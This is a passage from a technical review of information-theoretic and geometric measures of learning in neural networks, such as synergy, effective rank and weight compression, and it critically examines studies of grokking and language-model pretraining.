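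Later papers have mostly cited this result without testing it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) includes it among several measures that detect grokking without knowledge of the task, but argues that none of them explains why generalisation comes late. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) groups it with other accounts of grokking as a phase transition, and also lists rival accounts in which grokking is not one.

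Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, found a change in the opposite direction. They trained a tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, to classify small images as dresses, sneakers or bags, and measured the O-information of its three output scores. The O-information was strongly negative in the random starting state and jumped to a positive peak when accuracy improved. On satellite images of farmland, where the model overfitted, the O-information rose but stayed negative. Stramaglia co-wrote both papers.

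The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because one concerns output scores and the other hidden neurons. It is also doubtful that the image classifier grokked, since its training accuracy levelled off near 70% and it got fewer than 10% of the test bags right. Pomarico and colleagues noticed a small peak in O-information one training sweep before the jump, but the peak appeared in both tasks, including the one in which the classifier failed to generalise.

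### Partial information decomposition

O-information gives only the balance between synergy and redundancy. *Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, aims to measure each separately. It also requires a target, such as the correct label, so it ignores activity that has nothing to do with the task. The information that two neurons $S_1$ and $S_2$ carry about a target $T$ has four parts:

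$$I(T;S_1,S_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

$\text{Un}_1$ is the information that only $S_1$ provides, and $\text{Un}_2$ is the information that only $S_2$ provides. The first neuron alone gives $I(T;S_1) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$, and the second gives $I(T;S_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so solving them requires another definition, usually a formula for redundancy.

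The amount of synergy measured depends on the definition used. Let $T$ be on only when two independent fair coins both show heads. Together the coins carry 0.811 bits about $T$, and each alone carries 0.311. One popular formula sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. This gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy, although it seems odd to call independent coins redundant. Riedl and Rosas apply a different definition to the same example. It counts as synergy only the information someone could disclose about $T$ without revealing anything about either coin, which gives 0.311 bits of synergy. They note that some properties researchers want from these definitions are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose.

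With more than two neurons, there are also mixed terms, such as information available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together. The number of terms grows from 4 for two neurons to 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six, so a full decomposition of a layer with 250 neurons is infeasible.

### Representational complexity

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, condensed all these terms into one number. For each piece of information $\alpha$ about the label, let $\Pi_\alpha$ be its size in bits and $m_\alpha$ the smallest number of neurons from which it can be obtained. *Representational complexity* is the average

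$$C = \frac{1}{I(T;S)}\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha.$$

$C$ is 1 when single neurons provide all of the layer's information about the label, and it equals the number of neurons when any smaller group provides none of it. Two neurons with eight activation levels each score 1.89 out of a possible 2 when the label is the exclusive-or of their thresholded values.

This number also depends on the redundancy formula. If four neurons each hold one digit of a four-digit binary label, the formula that Ehrlich and colleagues chose gives a score of 1.67. A formula that counted each neuron's digit as unique information would give 1.

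The researchers trained a seven-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and analysed three hidden layers of only five neurons each, the most for which they could compute all the terms. They restricted the neurons to a few activation levels during both training and analysis. In an ordinary network, almost every input produces slightly different activations, so the information a layer carries about the label is either infinite or constant and can't be used to measure learning.

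Over 20 runs, $C$ fell during training, and deeper layers had lower values. The same happened in the last layers of a network for colour photographs, after a small initial rise. When the digit network had to output its answer in binary code, $C$ also rose briefly after about 10 epochs, then fell. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest the network may be reorganising its representation at that point.

When the labels were randomly shuffled, so that the network could only memorise them, $C$ peaked around epoch 200 as training accuracy rose. It then fell on the training images but stayed much higher on the test images. A fall in $C$ on the training data therefore does not prove that a network has learned a rule. The gap in $C$ between training and test data may be more informative. A smaller gap also appeared late in ordinary training. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open what the gap means for overfitting.

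In these networks, learning made information about the label easier to read from single neurons, whereas Clauw and colleagues associate learning with a rise in synergy. These findings can both be true, because O-information has no target and includes relations between neurons that don't concern the label. So more synergy is not in itself a sign of more learning.

In larger layers, the true value has to be approximated. Sampling five neurons at random gives no bound on it, because information that seems to require two of the sampled neurons may also be present in one that was left out. Treating groups of $d$ neurons as single units bounds the true value between the group score and $d$ times that score, but with 250 neurons in five groups of 50, the bounds differ by a factor of 50. *Shannon observables* (2025) uses quantities that are easier to compute in large networks. In its classifier,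 redundancy about the label rose sharply during the first epoch, consistent with the fall in $C$.

### A synergistic core in language models

Analysing only pairs is another way to avoid the explosion in the number of terms. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) analysed pairs of *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They studied models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and in the DeepSeek model they analysed *experts*, subnetworks that the model switches on selectively.

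Each model wrote 100-token responses to prompts that ranged from grammar correction to imaginative writing. At every token, the researchers recorded the size of each head's output as a single number. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the pair's next state was synergistic at both moments, and how much was redundant at both. For each head, they averaged these values over all pairs that included it. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

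Attention heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers ranked as mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a *synergistic core*, after a similar finding in the human brain. In Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints, the pattern was absent at the earliest training steps and formed gradually.

The untrained network is an important control, and this measure distinguishes it from the trained network, unlike the interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues tested. However, subtracting ranks shows only where synergy is relatively high. The average over all heads is always zero, so the curve can't show whether the network as a whole became more synergistic during training. The models also generated their own text, which was gibberish at early checkpoints and sentences at late ones, so part of the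 change may come from the text. Giving every checkpoint the same text would settle this.

The researchers also found that switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the redundant heads lowered scores the least.

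They also fine-tuned only half of the heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half worked better than training a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations over five runs each. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, it made no difference which half they trained.

The evidence from these interventions is stronger than any available for the synergy peak in grokking. It shows that the ranking picks out important heads, but not that synergy makes them important. Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers, so the comparison confounds synergy with depth. Comparing high-ranking and low-ranking heads within the same layer would separate the two.

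The redundancy formula is also somewhat unclear. The paper's methods section gives one definition, but Riedl and Rosas attribute a different one to the paper, even though Rosas is an author of both. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that summarizing a head with a single number discards most of what it computes, and that their analysis leaves out the layers between the attention layers, which hold a large share of the parameters.

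### Graphs of neuron interactions

Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, claim to measure emergence directly. They build their graphs of "neuron interactions" from the weights alone, without using activations. The distance between two neurons in neighbouring layers is $1/|w|$, where $w$ is the weight between them, so a weight of larger magnitude puts them closer together. They sampled 64 neurons per layer and averaged the results over ten samples.

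Starting from one neuron, they counted how many others lie within a distance $r$. In a *fractal* network, this number grows as a power of $r$. If the power varies from place to place, the network is *multifractal*, and a curve called its spectrum describes the variation. The width $w$ of the spectrum indicates how varied the local patterns are, and the position $\alpha_0$ of its peak indicates how irregular the network is. At training step $t$, the *degree of emergence* is

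$$E = \frac{w(t)}{w(0)}\,\log\frac{\alpha_0(0)}{\alpha_0(t)}.$$

$E$ starts at zero and rises if the network becomes more regular. For example, if the width grows by half and $\alpha_0$ falls by a fifth, then $E = 1.5 \times \log 1.25 \approx 0.33$.

In Pythia models with more than 100 million parameters, $\alpha_0$ fell until about step 35,000 and then levelled off. $E$ rose along with scores on several benchmarks, and larger models reached higher values. The correlation with benchmarks is weak support, since almost any quantity that changes quickly at first and slowly later will correlate with a benchmark score over training.

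The two smallest models, with 14 and 31 million parameters, did not show a lasting fall in $\alpha_0$. Xiao and colleagues left them out of the comparison with benchmarks, arguing that emergence requires self-organisation. This removed the cases most likely to count against the measure. On two other benchmarks, accuracy fluctuated instead of rising, which they attributed to the benchmarks themselves.

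The degree of emergence, $E$, also does not depend on the signs of the weights. Flipping the signs of half the weights at random would ruin a language model's performance without changing $E$. The measure describes how the sizes of the weights change during training, and the experiments do not connect it to the appearance of any particular ability.

### Does emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas propose a stricter use of the word. In their view, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Unlike a sudden rise in a benchmark score, this would not depend on how someone scores the test. One of their practical tests compares how well a property $V$ of the whole system predicts its own future with how well the parts $X_k$ predict it:

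$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+\ell}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+\ell}).$$

Suppose $V$ records whether an odd number of three bits are on, and $V$ stays constant while the bits otherwise vary at random. $V$ then predicts its own future perfectly, but no single bit helps predict it, so $\Psi = 1$. If the three bits are always identical and $V$ is their shared value, $\Psi = 1 - 3 = -2$. A negative result is inconclusive because the formula subtracts shared information once for every part that carries it, which can hide synergy.

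Riedl and Rosas consider the objection that simpler measures would be enough. They accept that researchers will often have to use O-information or pairwise estimates, but argue that interpreting these estimates requires distinguishing synergy from redundancy. They also consider the objection that heads in a transformer, teams of AI agents, and people working with AI have little in common. They reply that their predictions across these fields will show whether the comparison is more than an analogy.

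A more serious problem is that synergy is very common. The two-coin example above is synergistic under both definitions. Riedl and Rosas state their criterion as a necessary condition, but in their examples they treat positive synergy as confirming emergence, which would make a single logic gate emergent.

The result also depends on what counts as a part. Suppose a network must store a bit $b$ and also stores an unrelated random bit $a$. If one neuron stores $a$ and another stores the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$, the information about $b$ is entirely synergistic. If the neurons store $a$ and $b$ directly, there need not be any synergy, although together they hold the same information. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine the parts, the target or the timescale, and ask researchers to justify their choices and try alternatives.

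The proposal implies that, in grokking, redundancy should dominate while a network memorises, and the O-information of its hidden layer should flip from positive to negative when test accuracy jumps. A smooth drift in O-information alongside training accuracy would refute this. Riedl and Rosas cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support, but in that experiment synergy rose before the jump and was falling while test accuracy climbed. In the image classifier of Pomarico and colleagues, O-information went from negative to positive. A proper test would need to measure the signed O-information of hidden neurons in bits, using an estimator that can detect exclusive-or.

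## Measuring how many dimensions activations occupy

In large layers, synergy can only be measured across pairs, small groups or clusters of neurons. *Effective rank*, the number of dimensions that a layer's activations effectively occupy, covers all the neurons at once and takes little computing time. Researchers have used it to track language models with billions of parameters during training.

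### From a table of activations to a number

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), defined the measure for signal processing. For a layer of $d$ neurons, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run $N$ inputs through the network and write the activations in a table $Z$, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Subtract each column's average.
2. Compute the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the table. Each row is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and the singular values measure how widely the points spread along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the widest.
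3. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_k$ that add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, using natural logarithms.
5. Take the exponential of the entropy.

$$\text{erank}(Z) = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, each of the $k$ has a share of $1/k$, so the entropy is $\ln k$ and the effective rank is $k$. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the points spread in four directions but mostly in one. The entropy is then 0.940 and the effective rank is $e^{0.940} \approx 2.56$.

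Rescaling a single neuron changes the result, but rescaling all the activations by the same factor or renumbering the neurons does not. Renumbering was a problem for smoothing.

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) gave the measure its common name in machine learning. Some later papers use the same name for a version based on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. These are the variances along the same directions, so they are proportional to the squared singular values. Squaring gives more weight to the direction with the largest singular value, so values from the two versions are not comparable. The example above scores 2.56 with singular values and 1.33 with eigenvalues.

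Both versions depend only on how pairs of neurons vary together. Three identical on/off neurons have an effective rank of 1, so the measure detects their redundancy. But it misses the synergy among three on/off neurons linked by exclusive-or, which have an effective rank of 3, the same as three independent neurons.

The *decay exponent* $\alpha$ describes how quickly the variances shrink from one direction to the next. In many networks, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so plotting the eigenvalues against $i$ on logarithmic axes gives roughly a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. An exponent of 0 means equal variance in all directions. In a 100-dimensional space, exponents of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to effective ranks of 100, about 40 and about 5 in the eigenvalue version. He and Ozay (2022), in *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in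 Self-Supervised Learning*, treat the exponent as a scale from *whitened* features, which spread equally in every direction, to *collapsed* features, which are the same for every input.

### What a high or a low value can mean

A high effective rank doesn't necessarily indicate structure, because noise that spreads equally in all directions gets the highest possible score. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) gives an example from networks trained on time series. In a network with random starting weights, activations were spread almost evenly at first, then effective rank dropped quickly in nearly all layers. A network already trained on language started with a much lower effective rank.

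A high value can also reflect rich features. Garrido and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could sort images using the outputs of 110 image networks trained without labels. Within each training method, networks with a higher effective rank usually did better. One reason is that a linear classifier cannot produce more independent dimensions than it receives. But a high rank was necessary for good performance without guaranteeing it, and some degenerate networks had full rank and performed badly.

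A low effective rank is just as ambiguous. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered used five frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine. If activations contained only these ten waves in equal strength, their effective rank would be 10, which would reflect a compact algorithm. A network that had collapsed to nearly the same response for every input could have an equally low effective rank.

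An obvious remedy is to turn the entropy into a two-sided score, with the same kind of formula as $h(1-h)$ for binary strings. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, $\ln d$, gives the *normalised spectral entropy* $\tilde H$, which runs from 0 for a single direction to 1 for an even spread. The score

$$C = 4\tilde H(1-\tilde H)$$

is then 0 at both extremes and 1 in the middle. But $\tilde H = 1/2$ always corresponds to an effective rank of $\sqrt d$, or about 11 dimensions in a layer of 128 neurons and 64 in a layer of 4,096. Nothing about the task sets this optimum. The ten waves of the addition algorithm would score 0.997 in the narrower layer and 0.80 in the wider one, although the structure is the same.

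A high $C$ would not prove that the structure is useful either. Like the histogram scores, $C$ would stay the same if we shuffled the activations among the inputs. Independent random numbers with suitably chosen variances would also get the same score. Multiplying the entropy by a distance from the uniform distribution, as LMC complexity does, would not help, because both factors still depend only on the singular values.

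There is some evidence that an intermediate decay exponent is best. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ* (2022), found that image networks generalised best to new datasets when $\alpha$ was close to 1, which is also the value neuroscientists have measured in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. In their theoretical account, a classifier trained on the features takes very long to learn from the weak directions if the variances shrink too fast, and the theoretical limit on its errors on new data is higher if they shrink too slowly.

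Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) object in *LiDAR* that no condition on the spectrum alone is sufficient, because a simple linear transformation can give the activations any spectrum. With one training method for image networks, they also found that effective rank rose early and then dropped quickly, while accuracy peaked far from the maximum rank. They instead make several altered versions of each image, treat the variation among those versions as noise, and count only directions in which different images vary more than versions of the same image. When they varied one training setting at a time, this score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, against 0.58 for RankMe. When they varied all settings at random, the correlations were 0.84 for their score and 0.83 for RankMe.

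### Three phases of pretraining

*Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) applied the eigenvalue version of RankMe and the decay exponent to saved checkpoints from two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. For their main results, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token. The loss fell almost steadily throughout training, but effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

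| Phase | Effective rank | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Drops quickly | Repeated words regardless of context |
| Entropy-seeking | Grows two- to threefold | Came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training text |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | Improved sharply at factual questions |

The warm-up coincided with the learning rate's rise from zero. To track phrase memorisation, Li and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with those of a lookup program. The program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and predicts whatever usually followed it. In 72% of cases this run was at most four tokens long. Agreement with the program peaked late in the entropy-seeking phase and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly after that. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice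 science test, improved in both phases.

The phases occurred in the same order in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in intermediate layers, and on other texts, although the largest OLMo-2 model tracked seemed to begin another round of expansion and compression late in training. These results are the best evidence so far that a measure of activations can change direction without anything unusual in the loss.

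The evidence that effective rank tracks a model's abilities is much weaker. Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy had a correlation of −0.62 to −0.89 with effective rank, so accuracy was generally higher when the rank was lower. Yet accuracy also improved while the rank was rising. Because the rank rises and then falls, a model has the same rank at two points in training but different abilities at each, so a single measurement cannot show how capable the model is.

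When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from the models' activations, SciQ accuracy hardly changed. In OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. They conclude that a measure should include the whole spectrum. Effective rank does, but it weights each direction by its variance, so it gives the most weight to the directions whose removal hardly changed accuracy.

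Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a much simpler model with only linear layers. The model first separated the common classes, and then its activations expanded into more dimensions. By the time it learned the rare classes, it had run out of dimensions and reused the strongest ones, so its effective rank fell. The compression phase disappeared if all classes were equally common, if there were about as many dimensions as classes, or if the loss was squared error. Language models meet the conditions for compression, since some words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. The phases may therefore come from word frequencies and the loss function, without the model learning a new algorithm.

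After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues tracked an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through three stages of this training. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model then solved more competition mathematics problems than it had before that stage when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer than before when given 256. This is consistent with the model giving less varied answers as its activations became more concentrated, but results from a single model cannot establish that one caused the other.

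The researchers also associate the rise in rank during supervised fine-tuning with memorising the examples. They tested this on a different model, OLMo-2-1B, which they fine-tuned from various pretraining checkpoints. Longer pretraining improved the fine-tuned model on conversations like those it had trained on, but not on conversations from another dataset. The experiment varied the length of pretraining, so it does not show that a rise in rank during fine-tuning makes a model less robust.

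### Spectral entropy and grokking

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a fall in normalised spectral entropy, $\tilde H$, precedes grokking and can predict when it will happen. They trained ten one-layer transformers, each with a different random seed, on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. Every 200 steps they computed $\tilde H$ from the covariance of the 128 activations just before the output layer.

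$\tilde H$ fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, which took 14,360 steps on average. The effective rank fell correspondingly from about 44 dimensions to 19. The paper describes 0.609 as a critical threshold that every network crossed before it generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

This description does not match the definitions. The threshold, 0.609, is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, and individual networks ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. A network whose entropy fell steadily to 0.654 at generalisation could not already have crossed 0.609. The lead time comes from a separate criterion, a drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements (1,000 steps). It is measured to the point where test accuracy reaches 99%, so accuracy may have started climbing before the criterion was met.

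*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measured timing from the onset of grokking and found the opposite order. The steepest fall in rank came after the onset in 14 of 15 transformers and coincided with it in the other. The average delay was 850 steps. In 30 runs with multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without attention, the fall also came after the onset. The two studies differ in how they measure rank and date the jump, but together they give little reason to treat falling rank as a precursor to grokking.

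Truong and colleagues also tried to prevent the fall in entropy. At every training step, they replaced each input's activations with a mixture of 90% its own and 10% another input's. Grokking took 5,020 steps longer on average ($p = 0.044$). When they also made the overall size of the weights change as it normally would, 28 of 30 networks grokked, with an average delay of 8,304 steps. They conclude that the fall in entropy, rather than growth of the weights, is the main driver of generalisation in this setting.

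The mixing does not isolate the effect of entropy, though. If the two inputs are unrelated, the covariance of the mixture is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ times the original. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the spectral entropy stays the same. Mixing can affect entropy only by changing what the network learns. It also adds information about a different answer to each example, which could slow learning for reasons unrelated to entropy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that side effects on training could account for part of the delay. They also report that mixing kept entropy above the threshold, yet all ten networks in the basic experiment still generalised. If so, a network can generalise without its entropy crossing the threshold.

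For prediction, they fitted a formula for the number of steps remaining:

$$\Delta T \approx 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps before grokking. It explains 54% of the variation, and the 95% range for a single network is about 6,000 steps either way. The paper's headline error of 4.1% applies to the last step before grokking, when a forecast that grokking is about to happen is bound to be nearly right. Entropy predicted the remaining time much better than the size of the weights did, but the comparison left out the number of steps already taken. Since entropy declines steadily, it may predict the remaining time partly because it tracks how long the network has been training.

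The threshold carries over to closely related tasks but not much further. It was 0.589 for both multiplication and subtraction modulo 97. For combining permutations of five objects, a task with a different algebraic structure, it was 0.655, and the criterion for a rapid drop gave a warning in only five of ten networks. A forecaster would need to have already seen networks grok on the task to know which threshold to use.

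A multilayer perceptron trained on addition modulo 41 is the clearest counterexample. Its normalised entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The two-sided score $C$ would also have been misleading, rising from 0.73 to its maximum of 1 as the entropy passed 0.5 and then falling to 0.51, although the network never learned to add. Truong and colleagues suggest that this type of network lacks the right built-in tendencies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the multilayer perceptrons in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* grokked modular addition, as did the networks that Clauw and colleagues studied.

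The failed network did differ from the successful ones in the direction of its activations. In the successful transformers, the main directions came to line up with the sine and cosine waves of the known solution as entropy fell (the correlation between entropy and alignment was −0.82). In the multilayer perceptron, alignment stayed near zero. Measuring alignment, like measuring restricted and excluded loss, requires knowing the solution.

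### Change across layers

Effective rank can also change from layer to layer in a trained network, which is easy to confuse with change during training. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) also describe three phases in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, but these occur within a single pass through a network with fixed weights. They studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict the model's final output from that layer's activations, then placed the phase boundaries based on how much these maps changed from one layer to the next.

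In the first fifth of the layers, on average, effective rank rises as the network adds candidates for the next token. Over the next three-fifths, the rank is roughly stable while one candidate strengthens relative to the others. In the last fifth, the layers make much larger changes to the activations, concentrated in fewer directions, which put the chosen token into a form the output layer can use. In deeper models, most of the extra layers belong to the middle phase. These interpretations rest on correlations, since no experiment altered the activations to test them.

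Li and colleagues found that rank fell, rose and fell again in layers throughout the network, so the two sets of phases describe different things. Averaging over layers can also hide changes. When the language-trained network in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* learned time series, its average effective rank fell only moderately, because early and late layers lost dimensions while middle layers gained them.

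Even the shape of the curve across layers depends on how researchers pool the data. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) measured entropy for each prompt and found that it fell towards the middle layers and rose again towards the output. The layers that best separated texts by meaning came after the low point. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that layers with a higher effective rank better preserved the perceived similarities between colours, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.99 in most cases. This differs from the pattern across pretraining checkpoints, where a lower rank went with better science answers.

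### Cost and practical use

The main advantage of these measures is that they take little compute and need no labels. Garrido and colleagues computed a score from 25,600 images in a couple of minutes. Choosing training settings by the highest score instead of by labelled test results lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. Li and colleagues needed about 10,000 text samples per checkpoint. The compute required grows with the square of the number of neurons in the layer, but is still manageable for large models. In Truong and colleagues' small networks, monitoring added less than 1% to the training time.

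As with pattern entropy, the number of samples limits effective rank. With 1,000 inputs, a layer of 4,096 neurons cannot have an effective rank above 1,000. Garrido and colleagues also advise comparing rank only between runs that use the same training method, because other factors also affect performance.

Within those limits, effective rank can help researchers notice that a network has collapsed, choose between similar training runs, and find checkpoints that deserve closer study. Thilak and colleagues suggest reading it together with the loss, because a high rank with a low loss is a better sign of successful training than a high rank alone.

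## Measuring complexity by compressing the weights

Effective rank describes a network's activations, but the weights determine how the network computes them. If a network replaces a lookup table of memorized answers with a general rule, its weights should become easier to compress, because the rule can be shorter than the table. The size of the compressed weights plus the size of the program that unpacks them is an upper bound on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity, since the two together reproduce the original weights.

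### Why the raw file is mostly noise

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on arithmetic modulo 113 in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. Their single-layer network for addition has about 200,000 weights, which take up more than 6 million bits when stored as 32-bit numbers, whereas the 2,554 training answers contain only about 17,400 bits.

Most of the remaining bits come from the random starting values and from chance variation during training. If training moves a weight from 0.4817 to 0.6329, the network may work equally well with 0.63. An ordinary compressor preserves every digit whether or not the network needs it, and the last digits are random and therefore incompressible. When DeMoss and colleagues ran the compression program bzip2 on the raw weights throughout training, the file size hardly changed. It dipped slightly around step 1,000, when some of the networks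 generalised, but the curve would look flat on the scale of the paper's other plots.

### Letting the loss decide what to discard

Apparent complexity deals with noise by smoothing an object before compressing it, but someone has to choose the smoothing. DeMoss and colleagues use the network's loss instead. If $L$ is the loss on the training data before they simplify the weights and $L'$ is the loss afterwards, the *distortion* is the size of the change, and it has to stay below a tolerance $\epsilon$:

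$$|L' - L| < \epsilon.$$

Any detail that they can remove within this limit counts as noise. They look for the most compressible version of the weights as follows:

1. Approximate each weight matrix by one of lower rank. The matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each scaled by a singular value, and the method keeps the largest patterns until their singular values make up a share $\tau$ of the total. For a matrix of 128 by 512 weights, this saves space if at most 102 patterns remain. With 10 patterns, about 6,400 numbers replace 65,536.
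2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$.
3. Compute the loss of the simplified network. If it has changed by $\epsilon$ or more, reject this version.
4. Otherwise compress the result with bzip2 and record the file size.
5. Repeat with other values of $\tau$ and $\Delta$, using an optimiser that learns from earlier attempts, and keep the smallest file.

The resulting files are 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive compression. Rounding alone produced files about twice as large as both steps together.

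The loss gives a reason for keeping some details and discarding others, which the coffee automaton's squares and rounding levels did not, but the tolerance $\epsilon$ must still be chosen. The main results use $\epsilon = 1$, which is generous. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a network that gave every correct training answer a probability of 100% could drop to an average of about 37%. DeMoss and colleagues point out that the minimum description length principle would select the tolerance that gives the shortest total description. They also tried other tolerances, and the shape of the curve over training stayed the same.

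Ideally, a network's complexity would be the length of the shortest description of any weights that satisfy the limit. This would give a memorising network and a generalising one almost identical scores, because the limit depends on the original network only through its training loss, which is near zero for both. The practical method can distinguish them because it considers only rounded, lower-rank versions of the network's own weights. It measures how far rounding and rank reduction can simplify a particular network, which is arguably more useful, but the ideal definition does not justify this measure.

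### Rise and fall during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues trained networks on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with six random seeds each. Without regularisation, which pushes the weights to be simpler, compressed size rose as the networks memorised the training data and then stayed high. These networks never generalised. With regularisation, compressed size rose to a peak during memorisation and fell as test accuracy improved.

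The regularisation combined weight decay with two other methods. One adds random noise to all weights at every training step, which makes fine detail in their values useless. The other penalises the entropy of each weight matrix's singular values, which is used to calculate effective rank. The researchers added these methods because weight decay limits the size of a weight but not how many of its digits matter.

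The compression method exploits these same two kinds of simplicity, so part of the fall in size follows directly from how the researchers trained the networks. With rounding alone, the method failed to show a rise and fall in networks trained on addition and subtraction with only weight decay. A flat curve can thus mean that the compressor is too weak, and a falling curve can mean that training favoured the kinds of simplicity that the compressor handles best.

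Theory suggests some link between small weights and short programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the smallest possible total size of the weights, in suitable units, approaches $K/\log_2 K$ as $K$ grows. This is because the value of each weight holds only a few bits, but specifying its position among $n$ others takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so $n$ non-zero weights can store about $n\log_2 n$ bits. The theorem does not show that training with weight decay finds the network with the smallest weights, and the transformers in the grokking experiments do not apply the same layer repeatedly.

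DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. A fall in complexity that accompanies generalisation is weak evidence for this, since it could equally be a consequence of generalisation. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also found that several proxies for complexity dropped together when networks generalised, but this doesn't establish whether the drop or the generalisation came first.

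*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* found that rank fell after test accuracy rose, and a second set of runs showed the same order in 28 of 29 seeds. Forcing the weights to have low rank did not make networks grok sooner. The paper's main measure is the smallest number of directions per weight matrix that keeps changes in the network's outputs to 10% or less. Counting the directions needed to preserve accuracy can show compression that this output-based measure does not. The apparent timing of compression can therefore depend on the distortion function, and a loss averaged over training examples is only one option.

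### Scores from small Turing machines

Another family of estimators avoids file compressors, which mostly detect repetition. The *coding theorem method* runs a huge number of very small *Turing machines*, idealised computers that read and write symbols according to a fixed table of rules. It then counts how often each pattern appears among their outputs. Leonid Levin proved that if random programs produce a pattern often, a short program can produce it too. If a pattern makes up one in 1,000 outputs, its estimated complexity is $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits.

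The largest such survey covered about $2.6\times10^{13}$ machines and took 450 days of processor time, yet tables exist only for short strings and for grids of up to 4 by 4 binary digits. The *block decomposition method* (BDM) extends these tables to larger objects. It cuts the object into blocks, looks up the complexity $C(r_j)$ of each distinct block, and adds a small charge for the number of times $n_j$ that the block occurs:

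$$\text{BDM} = \sum_j \left[C(r_j) + \log_2 n_j\right].$$

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, applied BDM to small networks whose weights are only +1 or −1 when processing an input. They trained 200 networks for each design and compared the BDM score with the Shannon entropy of the same blocks. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for each measure's correlation with training loss, after smoothing and rescaling.

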